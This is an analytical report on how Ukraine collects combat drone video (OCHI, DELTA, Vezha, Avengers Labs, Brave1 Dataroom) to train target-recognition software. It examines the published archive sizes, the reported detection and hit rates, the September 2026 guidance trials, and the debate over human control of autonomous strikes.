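# Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces and combat drone video as AI training data

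## Who collects the footage and how it becomes training data

Military drones carry cameras so their crews can steer and aim, and whoever receives the video can also save it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainian crews have filmed very large numbers of scouting flights and attacks. By the spring of 2026, the country's drone units were flying more than 11,000 combat missions a day, according to figures from Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, published by UNITED24 Media. Saved footage can be used to train computer vision software, which finds and classifies objects in images. Training requires many images in which a person has already marked objects such as tanks or guns.

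Several Ukrainian systems collect or use this footage, and some have confusingly similar names. Most belong to the Defence Ministry, not to the people who fly the drones.

### The Unmanned Systems Forces

Ukraine founded the Unmanned Systems Forces in June 2024 as a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in the air, on land and at sea. According to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, the branch grew out of more than 60 drone companies and independent drone units that the army had begun to form in early 2023.

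The Unmanned Systems Forces' first task was largely to spread know-how. *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a small branch that picked out useful drones, wrote doctrine and trained other units. Its commander then was Vadym Sukharevskyi, who was later expected to move to the Marines (Farrell, 2026, *Ex-Unmanned Systems Forces commander Sukharevskyi to lead Ukraine's Marines, media reports*). The present commander is Robert Brovdi, call sign "Magyar", a former grain trader who volunteered in the first days of the invasion and rose to lead one of the most effective drone brigades (Arhirova, 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*). The branch now does a great deal of fighting. In December 2026 Ukraine was setting up a new command for long-range strikes, which does not change the branch, according to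 Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Long-Range Effects Command to Systematize Deep Strikes Into Russia* (2026).

The Unmanned Systems Forces remain small. In June 2026 RBC-Ukraine put the branch at 2.5 percent of the armed forces, with a plan to reach 5 percent, while *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), from the military news agency ArmyInform, gave three percent. Its commanders credit it with about a third of Russian losses, but accounts differ on how fast it reached that level. In February 2026, in remarks carried by UNITED24 Media, Syrskyi described a rise from 4 to 33 percent since the summer of 2025. Brovdi's report, which Euromaidan Press summarised in *Ukraine's drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*, put the branch's share of all targets hit at 21 percent in May 2025. The two men were probably measuring different things.

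A branch's share of drone strikes is a better guide to how much of the footage it shot than its share of all Russian losses. Kabachynskyi reported that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy counted 35,000 Russian soldiers struck by drones in December 2025, and that Brovdi claimed about 13,000 of them for his branch. That is about 37 percent. By these figures, other parts of the military carried out most of the drone strikes on troops, and they presumably shot most of the strike video too.

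The Unmanned Systems Forces have no known training archive of their own. Since July 2025 the branch has kept an electronic Combat Log, with a public dashboard of missions and results, but this is a record of flights and hits, not a training archive. Its strikes go through the ministry's DELTA system for verification, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026), so at least some evidence from its crews reaches the ministry. The branch is best understood as one supplier of footage among many, and public descriptions of the archives do not break the footage down by branch.

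### OCHI

OCHI is a non-profit digital system that gathers live video from drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, described its history in December 2024 in Reuters' *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*. The team built it in 2022 to show commanders the video from all the crews in their area side by side on one screen. They began storing the video only after the system was running, when they realised it could serve as a record of the war.

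The idea of training software on the recordings builds on that decision. By late 2024, when more than 15,000 crews were sending video, Dmitriev was calling the collection "food for the AI". He said that, besides spotting targets, a program could analyze tactics or work out the angles and trajectories at which a weapon does the most damage. These were hopes, and he named no finished model trained on the footage. He also said he was talking to representatives of some of Ukraine's foreign allies, but gave no details.

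There is little public information about OCHI after that. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026), a June 2026 report for the German broadcaster DW, described a government portal for allies and companies that held more than two million hours of combat footage, or 228 years. Dmitriev had given the same figures for OCHI eighteen months earlier. An archive that grows every day should not have the same total a year and a half later, and the ministry describes its own platform in terms of labelled images, taken mostly from DELTA. Most likely, old figures for OCHI were mistakenly applied to a different system. Dmitriev is also an adviser to the Defence Ministry, according to dev.ua's *Food for AI." Ukrainian system "Ochi" has collected 2 million hours*, so it is conceivable that some footage is shared, but there is no public confirmation of this.

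### The Defence Ministry's systems

DELTA, the military's digital command system, also began outside the state. Aerorozvidka, a group of technically skilled volunteers, started it in 2016, and the ministry took it over in 2023. It gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, assembled from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts and allied intelligence. CSIS found that officers came to treat it as the standard while an official competitor, Dzvin, fell into disuse. The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, founded in 2021, now develops DELTA. In 2024 its engineers began adding software that searches video and text for enemy forces.

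Vezha carries drone video in DELTA, letting drone crews, artillery and command posts watch the same stream and discuss it as they watch. A Territorial Defence unit, the 411th Separate Battalion, built the original platform for its own needs. The innovation center then developed a common version with help from two other streaming teams, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The battlefield video analysis platform known as Vezha is now accessible*. Artem Bielienkov, now chief of staff of the 412th Nemesis Regiment, previously worked on automation in the commander-in-chief's office. In a 2025 interview with the news site Censor.NET, *In UAV deployment, Ukraine has realized roughly 25% of its potential*, he recalled rolling out Vezha in the south during Ukraine's counteroffensive. Vezha was part of DELTA by late 2024.

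Avengers, the ministry's target-recognition software, works inside Vezha and marks possible targets in the video. Artem Martynenko said at a December 2024 event covered by the Odessa Journal that the full-scale invasion had given the developers thousands of photos and videos of enemy equipment, which they sorted, annotated and used to build what he called a "factory" for AI models. The innovation center showed DELTA and Avengers to allied officials that month, according to *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24* (2024), a notice from NATO's communications agency (NCIA).

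Avengers Labs is a platform where approved outsiders train their own models on the defence ministry's annotated frames, which are single video images in which people have marked and named the objects. Euromaidan Press reported in *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister, announced the scheme in spring 2026 and said images from tens of thousands of combat flights were already training DELTA's detection software. Ukrainian companies gained access in August (UNN, *Міноборони відкрило доступ до 5 млн кадрів із поля бою*, 10 August 2026). Britain joined in September, and British officials call the platform Avengers AI Labs, as does Livingstone (2026) in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*. The roughly five million frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, according to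 the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, and the collection keeps growing.

Brave1 Dataroom is a separate platform with a narrower purpose, initially to help Ukrainian developers build interceptors that find enemy drones by themselves. It holds ordinary and thermal images of targets in the air, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. Service members collected the material, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine in *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry launched the platform in early 2026 within Brave1, a state programme for defence start-ups, together with the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the armed forces, a military intelligence research institute and Palantir, the American company whose software it runs on.

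### Points for verified strikes

Ukraine also awards drone units points for kills through a scheme called E-Points (Army Technology, 2026). The same article covers a January 2026 awards ceremony at which the government claimed 819,737 drone strikes for 2025. The official count includes only verified strikes. Drone footage is the obvious proof, so units that want credit have good reason to record their attacks and submit the clips.

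The points scheme encourages documenting strikes, which is not quite the same as encouraging the supply of training data. Public accounts of the scheme do not tie points to filling an archive or indicate whether a clip that proves a kill goes on to Avengers Labs. Clips of successful attacks would also make an unbalanced dataset, because they contain few empty fields, civilian tractors or burnt-out wrecks, and software needs many examples of these to learn to ignore them.

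### From a video to a trained model

When a reconnaissance drone films an armoured vehicle, the crew needs the picture at once to report the vehicle or direct fire at it. Many units also keep records to review their own work. The Apache drone battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade, part of the Air Assault Forces, records and analyses every flight to see what worked, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *The Work of the “Apache” UAV Battalion of the 81st Airmobile Brigade* (2026).

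The video then has to leave the unit. Vezha can stream it live to a command post, but the ministry does not explain in its announcements how frames from a live stream become stored training images.

The next step is selecting which footage to use. At 25 frames a second, one minute over the same wood yields 1,500 almost identical pictures, most of which add little to a model's training. What crews film also differs from what developers need. On 3 December 2026 the Unmanned Systems Forces reported hitting 769 shelters and dugouts, 423 drones and only two armoured fighting vehicles, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Unmanned Systems Forces Set New Record, Striking 875 Russian Personnel* (2026). An unfiltered set of recent strike footage would therefore show many dugouts and hardly any armour. Developers also look for variety in the conditions. The aerial images in Brave1 Dataroom span different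 weather, times of day and sensors, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry removes identifying details from material for Avengers Labs and delays its release to protect soldiers still in the field.

A person then labels the chosen frame, typically by drawing a box around the vehicle and naming its type. Much of a dataset's value comes from this slow work. Samuel Bendett, a specialist at the Center for a New American Security, told Reuters that people recognise a road, a natural obstacle or an ambush by intuition, while a machine has to be trained on what is and is not one. If annotators confuse two kinds of vehicle, the model will reproduce the error.

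During training, the model predicts where the object is in each frame and what it is. A program compares each prediction with the human label and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this over the whole collection many times. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Reuters that models recognise targets by shape and colour, so image quality matters as well as quantity. UNITED24 Media reported that outside developers submit their training and testing code to the ministry's platform, which runs it where the data are stored.

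Developers test the model on images that were not used in training. This is easy to get wrong with video because consecutive frames are nearly identical. If one frame of the vehicle by the wood is used for training and the next for testing, the model can score well by matching the scene it was trained on. A fair test uses footage from other flights, and preferably from other places and seasons.

Two measures describe the outcome:

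recall = real targets the software found ÷ all real targets in the images

precision = alerts that were real targets ÷ all alerts

If test footage contains 50 enemy vehicles and the software raises 60 alerts, 40 of them correct, its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent, and its precision is 40 out of 60, or about 67 percent. It missed 10 vehicles and raised 20 false alarms, any of which might be a farmer's truck. Detection software normally gives each alert a confidence score, and its developers choose the score below which it raises no alert. A lower threshold catches more real targets but usually brings more false alarms. Recall alone is therefore not very informative, since a program that marked every object in view would score 100 percent.

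A model that passes goes into service. In Vezha, it draws an operator's attention to something in the video. Similar software on board a drone can steer it autonomously on its final approach to a target that a human operator has already chosen.

Models keep needing new footage because Russian forces change how their equipment looks. A tank under netting, or with a metal cage welded over its turret, has a different outline from the tanks in older footage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that the innovation center has kept training Avengers on new material to cope with tanks camouflaged in forests and infantry fighting vehicles moving on dirt roads. New weapons create the same problem. In August 2026 Brovdi told Arhirova that the concentration of jet-powered Shaheds had risen two and a half times within weeks. A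 model trained on earlier versions may perform poorly on the faster aircraft until crews have filmed enough of them and annotators have labelled the footage.

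## The reported size of the archives

Published figures for Ukraine's drone footage are given in hours, terabytes, flights, streams and frames, which makes the size of the archives easy to misjudge. The Defence Ministry's 5 million labelled frames would last only about 56 hours if played as continuous video, while OCHI holds 2 million hours. OCHI stores video as crews send it in, whereas the ministry counts single images that people have selected and labelled.

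### Published totals

OCHI has the largest published total for a single archive. In December 2024 Dmitriev told Reuters that it had collected 2 million hours of video since 2022 from more than 15,000 drone crews, and that the fighting added five or six terabytes a day on average. This still appears to be the latest public count. If the archive kept growing at its earlier average of about 2,000 hours a day, it would have reached roughly 3.4 million hours by early December 2026, but it may have grown faster or slower, or OCHI may have deleted old material.

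Ukraine's Ministry of Defence measures the archive in frames. *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (Hunder, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Fedorov spoke of "millions of annotated images" from tens of thousands of combat flights. In August the ministry gave a more specific figure for Avengers Labs, 5 million frames. The most recent count, which Livingstone reported on 25 September, is more than 5 million frames, plus sensor data covering millions of object detections. The August and September totals are both round numbers, so they don't show how fast the collection is growing.

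The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, published on 24 August, describes the same platform in terms of thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors capturing "millions of objects". It gives no number of frames or hours.

Enabled Intelligence, a data-labelling company in Virginia, announced in June 2026 that it was adding more than 500,000 hours of drone video from the war to its library. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, said the footage was already labelled and was available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). He did not disclose where it came from. He called it "Ukraine conflict drone footage", which could mean video from either side's drones, although Kertai (2026), in *Automating Drones*, called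 it "real Ukrainian drone footage". There is no public evidence that it came from OCHI or the ministry.

Some reports give totals for the whole country without naming an archive. In January, *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI* (Hunder, 2026) reported that Ukraine had "millions of hours" of drone footage. OCHI's 2 million hours alone would justify that phrase, so it is not evidence of another archive. In March, Euromaidan Press wrote of more than 9,000 drones in the air and "many terabytes" of footage a day, but "many" is too vague to compare with Dmitriev's five or six.

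### Hours, terabytes, flights, streams and frames

Running time doesn't measure how much of a video shows vehicles. An hour of footage might show a column of vehicles throughout, or a parked truck for one minute and treetops for the rest.

The size of a video archive in terabytes depends heavily on picture quality and on how much the software compresses the files. A sharper camera can double the size of a recording without capturing any more tanks. Large volumes of data can also be useless for training if nobody keeps them. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives the example of American warships, which produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day. That is at least 25 times OCHI's daily intake, but the chief technology officer of the US Naval Surface Forces said that the navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it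 and so cannot train models on the rest.

The number of flights gives some idea of how varied the footage might be, but not of how much there is. Fedorov's "tens of thousands" of flights, read as 20,000 to 90,000, would take Ukrainian crews roughly two to eight days at the spring 2026 rate of more than 11,000 combat missions a day. The labelled frames therefore come from a very small part of the war's flying. If the 5 million frames in the August total came from a similar number of flights, each flight supplied an average of 55 to 250 frames, or two to ten seconds of video.

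The ministry's detection software analyses more than 100,000 streams a month. A stream is a live video connection of no fixed length, and the ministry has not said how long these streams last. They would total about 17,000 hours a month if they averaged ten minutes, or 100,000 hours if they averaged an hour. Software can also analyse a stream without anyone saving it.

Frames are the most useful unit for training, but the number of frames does not show how many different targets a collection contains. One frame can contain six vehicles, and a hundred frames of one tank produce a hundred detections of the same tank. "Millions of objects" could therefore mean a very wide range of equipment or the same vehicles many times over.

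At 25 frames a second, a common rate for video, the totals for OCHI and Avengers Labs convert as follows:

5 million frames ÷ 25 frames a second = 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours

2 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 25 frames a second = 180 billion frames

180 billion frames ÷ 5 million frames = 36,000

OCHI's video would therefore contain about 36,000 frames for every labelled frame in Avengers Labs. This ratio compares only the sizes of the two archives, which may not overlap at all, so it does not show what share of OCHI's video Ukraine has labelled. Most of the ministry's frames come from DELTA, and the ministry has not said where the rest come from. Some crews may also have sent video of the same flight to both systems, so adding the published totals could count some footage twice.

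The labelled collection covers more than 56 hours of flying, because nobody would choose 5 million consecutive frames. If annotators took one frame from every second of video, 5 million frames would span about 1,400 hours. At one frame every ten seconds, they would span almost 14,000. The ministry says it adds material with practical value in combat, and Yurii Myronenko, its inspector general, said that data with direct operational relevance get priority, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

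Developers partly disagree about how much the raw volume matters. A developer of drone software for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that the difficulty is getting enough properly labelled and cleaned data, and that labelling is among the most expensive parts of the work. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, put more weight on quantity and said his company had trained its AI on "millions" of videos. The two positions are partly compatible. More footage gives annotators more examples of rare vehicles and bad weather to choose from, but someone still has to find and label them.

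The Enabled Intelligence collection is hard to compare with the ministry's for the same reason. Half a million hours at 25 frames a second is 45 billion frames. A person who looked at each for one second would need more than 1,400 years without breaks. The company must therefore have labelled selected frames or used software to carry labels from one frame to the next, and it probably did both. Kant gave no number of labelled frames, so the collection could contain more labelled images than Avengers Labs or far fewer.

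### Checking OCHI's figures against each other

Dmitriev gave figures for total hours of video, connected crews and terabytes a day, which should be consistent with one another. About 1,000 days passed between the full-scale invasion and his interview.

2 million hours ÷ 1,000 days = 2,000 hours a day

2,000 hours ÷ 15,000 crews = 8 minutes per crew a day

6 terabytes ÷ 2,000 hours = 3 gigabytes an hour

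Three gigabytes an hour is just under 7 megabits a second, an ordinary rate for compressed high-definition video. Five terabytes a day instead of six would give 2.5 gigabytes an hour, which is also plausible.

Eight minutes a day per crew looks low partly because not every crew flies every day. The calculation also spreads the footage evenly over a period in which the system was growing. OCHI did not have 15,000 crews in 2022, and its team began saving video only after the system was running. By late 2024 the daily intake was probably well above the average. If it was 4,000 hours, each crew supplied an average of 16 minutes a day and each hour of video took up 1.5 gigabytes, which is still reasonable for lower-quality footage.

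Six terabytes a day for 1,000 days is 6,000 terabytes, which would fit on about 300 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A non-profit group could plausibly manage that much storage.

This check can reveal a large mistake, such as confusing minutes with hours. If Dmitriev had meant 2 million minutes, OCHI would have received only about 33 hours of video a day, and six terabytes a day would work out at 180 gigabytes an hour, far too much for compressed video from a small drone. Hours are much more plausible. But all three numbers came from the same person, and his team may have estimated the hours from the amount of storage in use, in which case the figures would be consistent even if the estimate were wrong.

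### Mix-ups in press reports

Several news reports have combined figures from different archives. The most consequential is the June 2026 DW report, which apparently attributed OCHI's two million hours of footage to the government's portal. The report's figure for daily intake, more than five terabytes, also matches what Dmitriev had said about OCHI. Ritters added that allies and companies had "direct access" to the footage.

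The DW report was also wrong about access, because it implied that a foreign company would receive two centuries of raw combat film. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence offers companies the chance to train a model on a much smaller set of selected images, which stay on the ministry's own platform. *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, the ministry's March announcement of the scheme, describes millions of annotated frames and training "without direct access to sensitive databases".

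Other sources have reported the frames as videos. Steckler and Winter-Levy wrote that Fedorov had announced the release of "millions of drone videos", and later in the same essay referred to "millions of hours" of combat footage. UNITED24 Media used both "millions of drone videos" and "millions" of annotated frames for the same platform. A million videos of one minute each would contain 1.5 billion frames, 300 times the ministry's August total. The ministry mentions annotated video as well as photographs, so the platform probably holds some clips, but the ministry has not said how many.

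The August announcement led to similar confusion. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* opens with "millions of hours" of footage, a figure the ministry had not given for Avengers Labs. DroneXL (2026) wrote that the platform "takes in" about 100,000 drone video feeds a month. The ministry had said that detection software trained on the dataset processes that many streams, which does not mean that all of them are added to the dataset.

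The Enabled Intelligence footage has caused confusion about ownership. The headline of RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage* (2026) credits the Ukrainian state with the offer, although the article is about an American company opening its own library. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* correctly names the company but attributes the ministry's millions of annotated frames to Brave1 Dataroom. The ministry had placed those frames on a platform at its innovation center, which developed Avengers Labs.

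### What outsiders have not checked

No independent body has published a count of any of these collections. DroneXL noted in August that nobody outside the system had audited the ministry's numbers. Major firms audit the security of the ministry's platform every year, according to UNITED24 Media, but those audits cover whether intruders can get at the data, not how many frames there are or whether the labels are correct.

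All three owners have reason to want their archives to look large. Hunder reported that Fedorov has called Ukraine's wartime data one of its "cards" in negotiations with other countries. Dmitriev was discussing OCHI with foreign allies when he gave his figures, and Kant's company supplies labelled data to customers. This does not show that they exaggerated. OCHI's numbers are at least consistent, and 5 million labelled frames is a believable total for a ministry that has been annotating footage for years.

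The ministry has not published the details that matter most for training: how many of its frames show each type of target, how many are thermal images, how many are near-duplicates and how often annotators made mistakes. A collection with 4 million frames of tanks in summer daylight and a few thousand of air defence systems at night could have the same total as a well-balanced one, but models trained on it would probably be much worse at finding air defence systems in the dark.

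## What the targeting tools trained on the footage can do

Most public information about Avengers' performance comes from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In 2024 the ministry said the software was detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and fixed cameras. By spring 2026 Vezha's automatic detection was running on roughly 50,000 video streams, according to UNITED24 Media. In August 2026 the ministry gave a figure of more than 100,000 streams a month and said the software finds 70 percent of all enemy targets in real time.

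These figures don't form a trend, because the counts are probably based on different definitions of a target. Twelve thousand detections a week is more than 600,000 a year, far more vehicles and guns than Russia could plausibly have at the front, so the 2024 total almost certainly includes many repeat sightings. UNITED24 Media wrote that the 50,000 streams yielded "thousands" of potential targets a month, which, taken literally, is a steep drop from about 50,000 a month in 2024.

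The software also examines only a small part of the available video. DELTA carried more than 75,000 streams a day in mid-2026, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. That is about 2.25 million a month, so 100,000 would be 4 to 5 percent, if the ministry counts streams the same way in both places. A likely reason is the cost of computing. Kateryna Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025. She found that when the Vezha team analysed video after a flight, it used the software only on the hardest footage, such as low-resolution or high-altitude recordings. If the ministry measured the 70 percent on footage like that, it is more impressive than the same result on clear video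 from a low-flying drone.

### What the 70 percent measures

The 70 percent figure is recall. The ministry has published no figure for precision, the share of alerts that are correct, and has not described the test footage or its counting method.

An invented example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose the footage contains 1,000 real targets and the software finds 700 of them. Its precision then depends on how many false alerts it raises:

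with 300 false alerts: 700 ÷ 1,000 alerts = 70 percent

with 2,000 false alerts: 700 ÷ 2,700 alerts = about 26 percent

With 300 false alerts, more than two-thirds of all alerts are real targets. With 2,000, almost three-quarters are false, and tired operators may start to ignore them. Reconnaissance video mostly shows fields, trees and roads, so the software has many chances to raise a false alert. If it raised one per stream, operators would have to dismiss more than 100,000 a month.

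The ministry could probably publish a precision figure. Bondar reported that the Avengers team had built a separate validation set, partly to measure false positives. For a given tank, the set includes examples in different colours, hidden in bushes or under anti-drone netting. Another Ukrainian system in her study, the acoustic drone detector Zvook, has a reported false-positive rate of 1.6 percent.

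A detection rate also depends on what counts as one target. In October 2025 the Ukrainian minister Denys Shmyhal said that the software identified 70 percent of "unique" enemy equipment units, in an average of 2.2 seconds, UNITED24 Media reported. A tank that stays in view for ten seconds appears in about 250 frames. If the ministry counts each tank once, software that recognises it in only five of those frames still counts as having found it. That is enough to alert an operator, but a drone that has to track the tank needs much steadier recognition.

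The 70 percent figure has stayed the same while its stated scope has widened. An earlier ministry article, Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*, applied it to enemy vehicles and equipment. Shmyhal said in October 2025 that work on night detection was still under way. By August 2026 the figure covered "all enemy targets", and the ministry said the software worked by day and by night. The software may have improved enough to handle harder cases at the same rate, or the ministry may have reused an old number with looser wording. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* added to the confusion by calling the figure "70% accuracy", which a reader could easily take to mean that seven in ten alerts are correct.

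Any recall figure also depends on a count of the targets that were really there. In practice, annotators mark the targets they see in the test footage. A hidden howitzer that neither the annotators nor the software noticed doesn't count as a miss, so true recall against camouflaged equipment is probably lower than measured recall.

### Marking, final approach and area search

A trained model can mark possible targets in video for a person to judge. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with an assistance group for Ukraine, described this use in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. An operator has 30 live feeds on a Vezha screen when an alert flashes beside one. The operator looks at the picture, classifies the object only as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car" or "unknown", and publishes it to DELTA's shared map. Nearby crews can then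 see it, and a local commander can decide whether to attack. An operator who catches a false alert at this stage loses a few seconds.

A drone can fly its final approach autonomously once a pilot has chosen a target. In a demonstration for CSIS by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot found a moving truck in the camera picture and flipped a switch. One algorithm then followed the truck while another flew the drone. The software typically takes over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. The main purpose is to beat jamming, which often cuts the radio link close to the target. The software typically fails by losing the target or drifting onto something else. In early 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle but then hit a pile of debris.

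In an area search, a person sends the drone to a place and the drone looks for a target there. The ministry says it detects the target autonomously and acts "in accordance with the mission logic", which could mean attacking at once or reporting back and waiting for approval. If it attacks at once, a false alert would lead it to strike the wrong thing.

The ministry named the final approach and the area search as two of the most common uses of models trained on the Avengers dataset, but Andreasen wrote that systems which search for, select and attack targets on their own "remain uncommon". Both may be right, because the ministry was describing what models trained on its data are for, including models companies are still developing, while Andreasen was describing what he saw units using. Some area searches may also be for aircraft. The dataset includes Shahed attack drones, and an interceptor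 can recognize one in open sky much more easily than a drone can recognize a truck in a village.

### Hit rates with and without an autonomous final approach

Bondar wrote in her CSIS study that autonomous navigation raises the share of drone attacks that succeed from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. She based this on interviews rather than a trial, and says several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. People who launch drones every day have a fair idea of how many they use per target, so their agreement is some evidence. But companies that sell drones benefit from a high number, and Bondar does not give the number of flights behind the estimate or say whether it includes drones lost on the way.

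Bondar also wrote that units could often achieve with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine. This is consistent with the estimated success rates. At 10 to 20 percent, a unit needs an average of five to ten drones for one hit, and at 70 to 80 percent it needs fewer than two. The two sets of figures may be the same estimate, though, since the interviewees could have worked out one from the other.

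How much the technology helps depends heavily on the pilot. Bondar summarised the improvement as three to four times as many successes, which fits a pilot who starts with a 20 percent success rate. A pilot who starts at 10 percent would succeed seven or eight times as often. But frontline operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so they would succeed only 1.4 to 2.7 times as often. The biggest benefit may be that a soldier with little training can do what previously took an expert. Bondar reported that people learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

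Even that smaller improvement is doubtful for the best pilots. Andreasen wrote, more than a year after Bondar, that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the last stretch manually because they destroy more targets that way. A good pilot can pick the exact point to hit, cope with a partly hidden vehicle and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong feature. The two accounts probably differ partly because they define success differently. Bondar noted that the guidance systems usually hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point, and a hit on the front armour may not stop the tank.

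It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from Ukraine's footage. Bondar told Breaking Defense that most of the guidance algorithms began as free, publicly available models that developers retrained on classified combat data. They often did this for one sector of the front and one type of drone, because a tank looks different from high above than from a small attack drone flying just over the ground. But the Ukrainian company ZIR System trained its target-recognition software on open-source data, according to the same CSIS study. Software also needs less data on what Russian tanks look like to follow an object a pilot has already marked than to find one. The clearest evidence would come from a trial of two identical drones, one with a model trained on public images and the other with a model trained on the ministry's frames, but nobody has published such a trial.

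Three months after Bondar's study, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concluded that neither Ukraine nor Russia had used AI-guided drones at scale. Bondar's count is consistent with this. She could confirm only 10,000 AI-guided drones among the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in 2024, about half a percent, though she thought the real number might be much higher. The two studies differ more on how well the technology worked. The institute cited a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years and called the technology "raw". He said the drones had trouble following moving targets and the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, whereas Bondar had reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Camera quality could explain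 some of the gap, since many cheap drones still used low-resolution analogue video.

### The September 2026 trials

The best public test so far addressed both of the manufacturer's complaints. In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 tested guidance systems from seven companies under a single scenario, which the ministry describes in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

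Seven teams with three attempts each make at most 21 flights, too few to give a precise hit rate. A system that hits half the time has a 50 percent chance of getting at least two hits in three attempts, and one that hits 70 percent of the time has a 78 percent chance. If all seven systems had a true hit rate of 50 percent, six or more would pass about 6 percent of the time, so a rate that low is unlikely but not impossible. At 70 percent, six or more would pass slightly over half the time. The result therefore fits Bondar's estimate without confirming it, and the companies' systems may differ a lot from one another.

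The ministry has not published each team's number of hits, the speed of the vehicle or whether anyone jammed the drones. Its description mentions one target and no civilian cars, decoys or wrecks that the software might confuse with it. The trial therefore mainly tested whether the software could lock onto a vehicle and follow it, and shows little about whether it can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one. The drones were fairly large, with propellers of more than 10 inches and a payload of at least 2 kilograms, so smaller models might do worse. The ministry did not say whether any of the companies had used Avengers Labs, which had opened to Ukrainian firms only a month earlier.

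Use in combat has clearly grown since the Institute for the Study of War's report. In its account of the trials, the ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year. It gave no starting number, so this could mean a rise from 100 strikes a month to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Some of the increase reflects the overall growth of drone warfare. The monthly total of confirmed strikes in DELTA almost doubled between January and June, from 105,798 to 200,218, so the share of strikes that used AI guidance would have risen about fivefold.

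The market has also grown. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, and troops can choose from 46 AI products on Brave1's online marketplace, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026). The institute's 2025 description of AI-guided drones as rare and experimental is out of date. It is unknown whether they now account for a large part of Ukraine's strikes.

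### Whether an operator decides

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) opposes weapons that choose and attack people without human control. UNITED24 Media presented this as an objection to Ukraine's training programme, alongside a reply from Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, who said that the software detects a target and recommends an attack, but the decision "ultimately lies with the operator". After the September trials, the ministry again said that a human still decides whether to carry out a strike.

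That reply works well for marked targets in Vezha, where a person looks at every alert before anyone acts on it. It also largely covers the autonomous final approach. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The definition excludes software that helps people decide and weapons whose only autonomy is in functions such as locking onto a target that a person has already chosen.

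Haye Kesteloo of DroneXL argued that when software handles the lock and the final manoeuvres, the human's role starts to look more like approving a mission than deciding to kill. The strongest reason for concern is the delay between the pilot's choice and the impact. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 30 seconds to cover 500 metres, long enough for a soldier to raise his hands or for a civilian car to pull alongside. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack. The pilot has still seen and chosen the particular vehicle or person, however.

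The reply does not cover an area search in which the drone may attack without an operator's approval. The operator decides to send the drone and sets its rules but does not choose the target, and may learn what it was only after the strike, if at all. This fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC argues that a commander must judge in advance whether every strike such a weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. That may be manageable for an hour over empty sea, but it is much harder near a road that civilians still use, and harder still without a reliable figure for false alerts.

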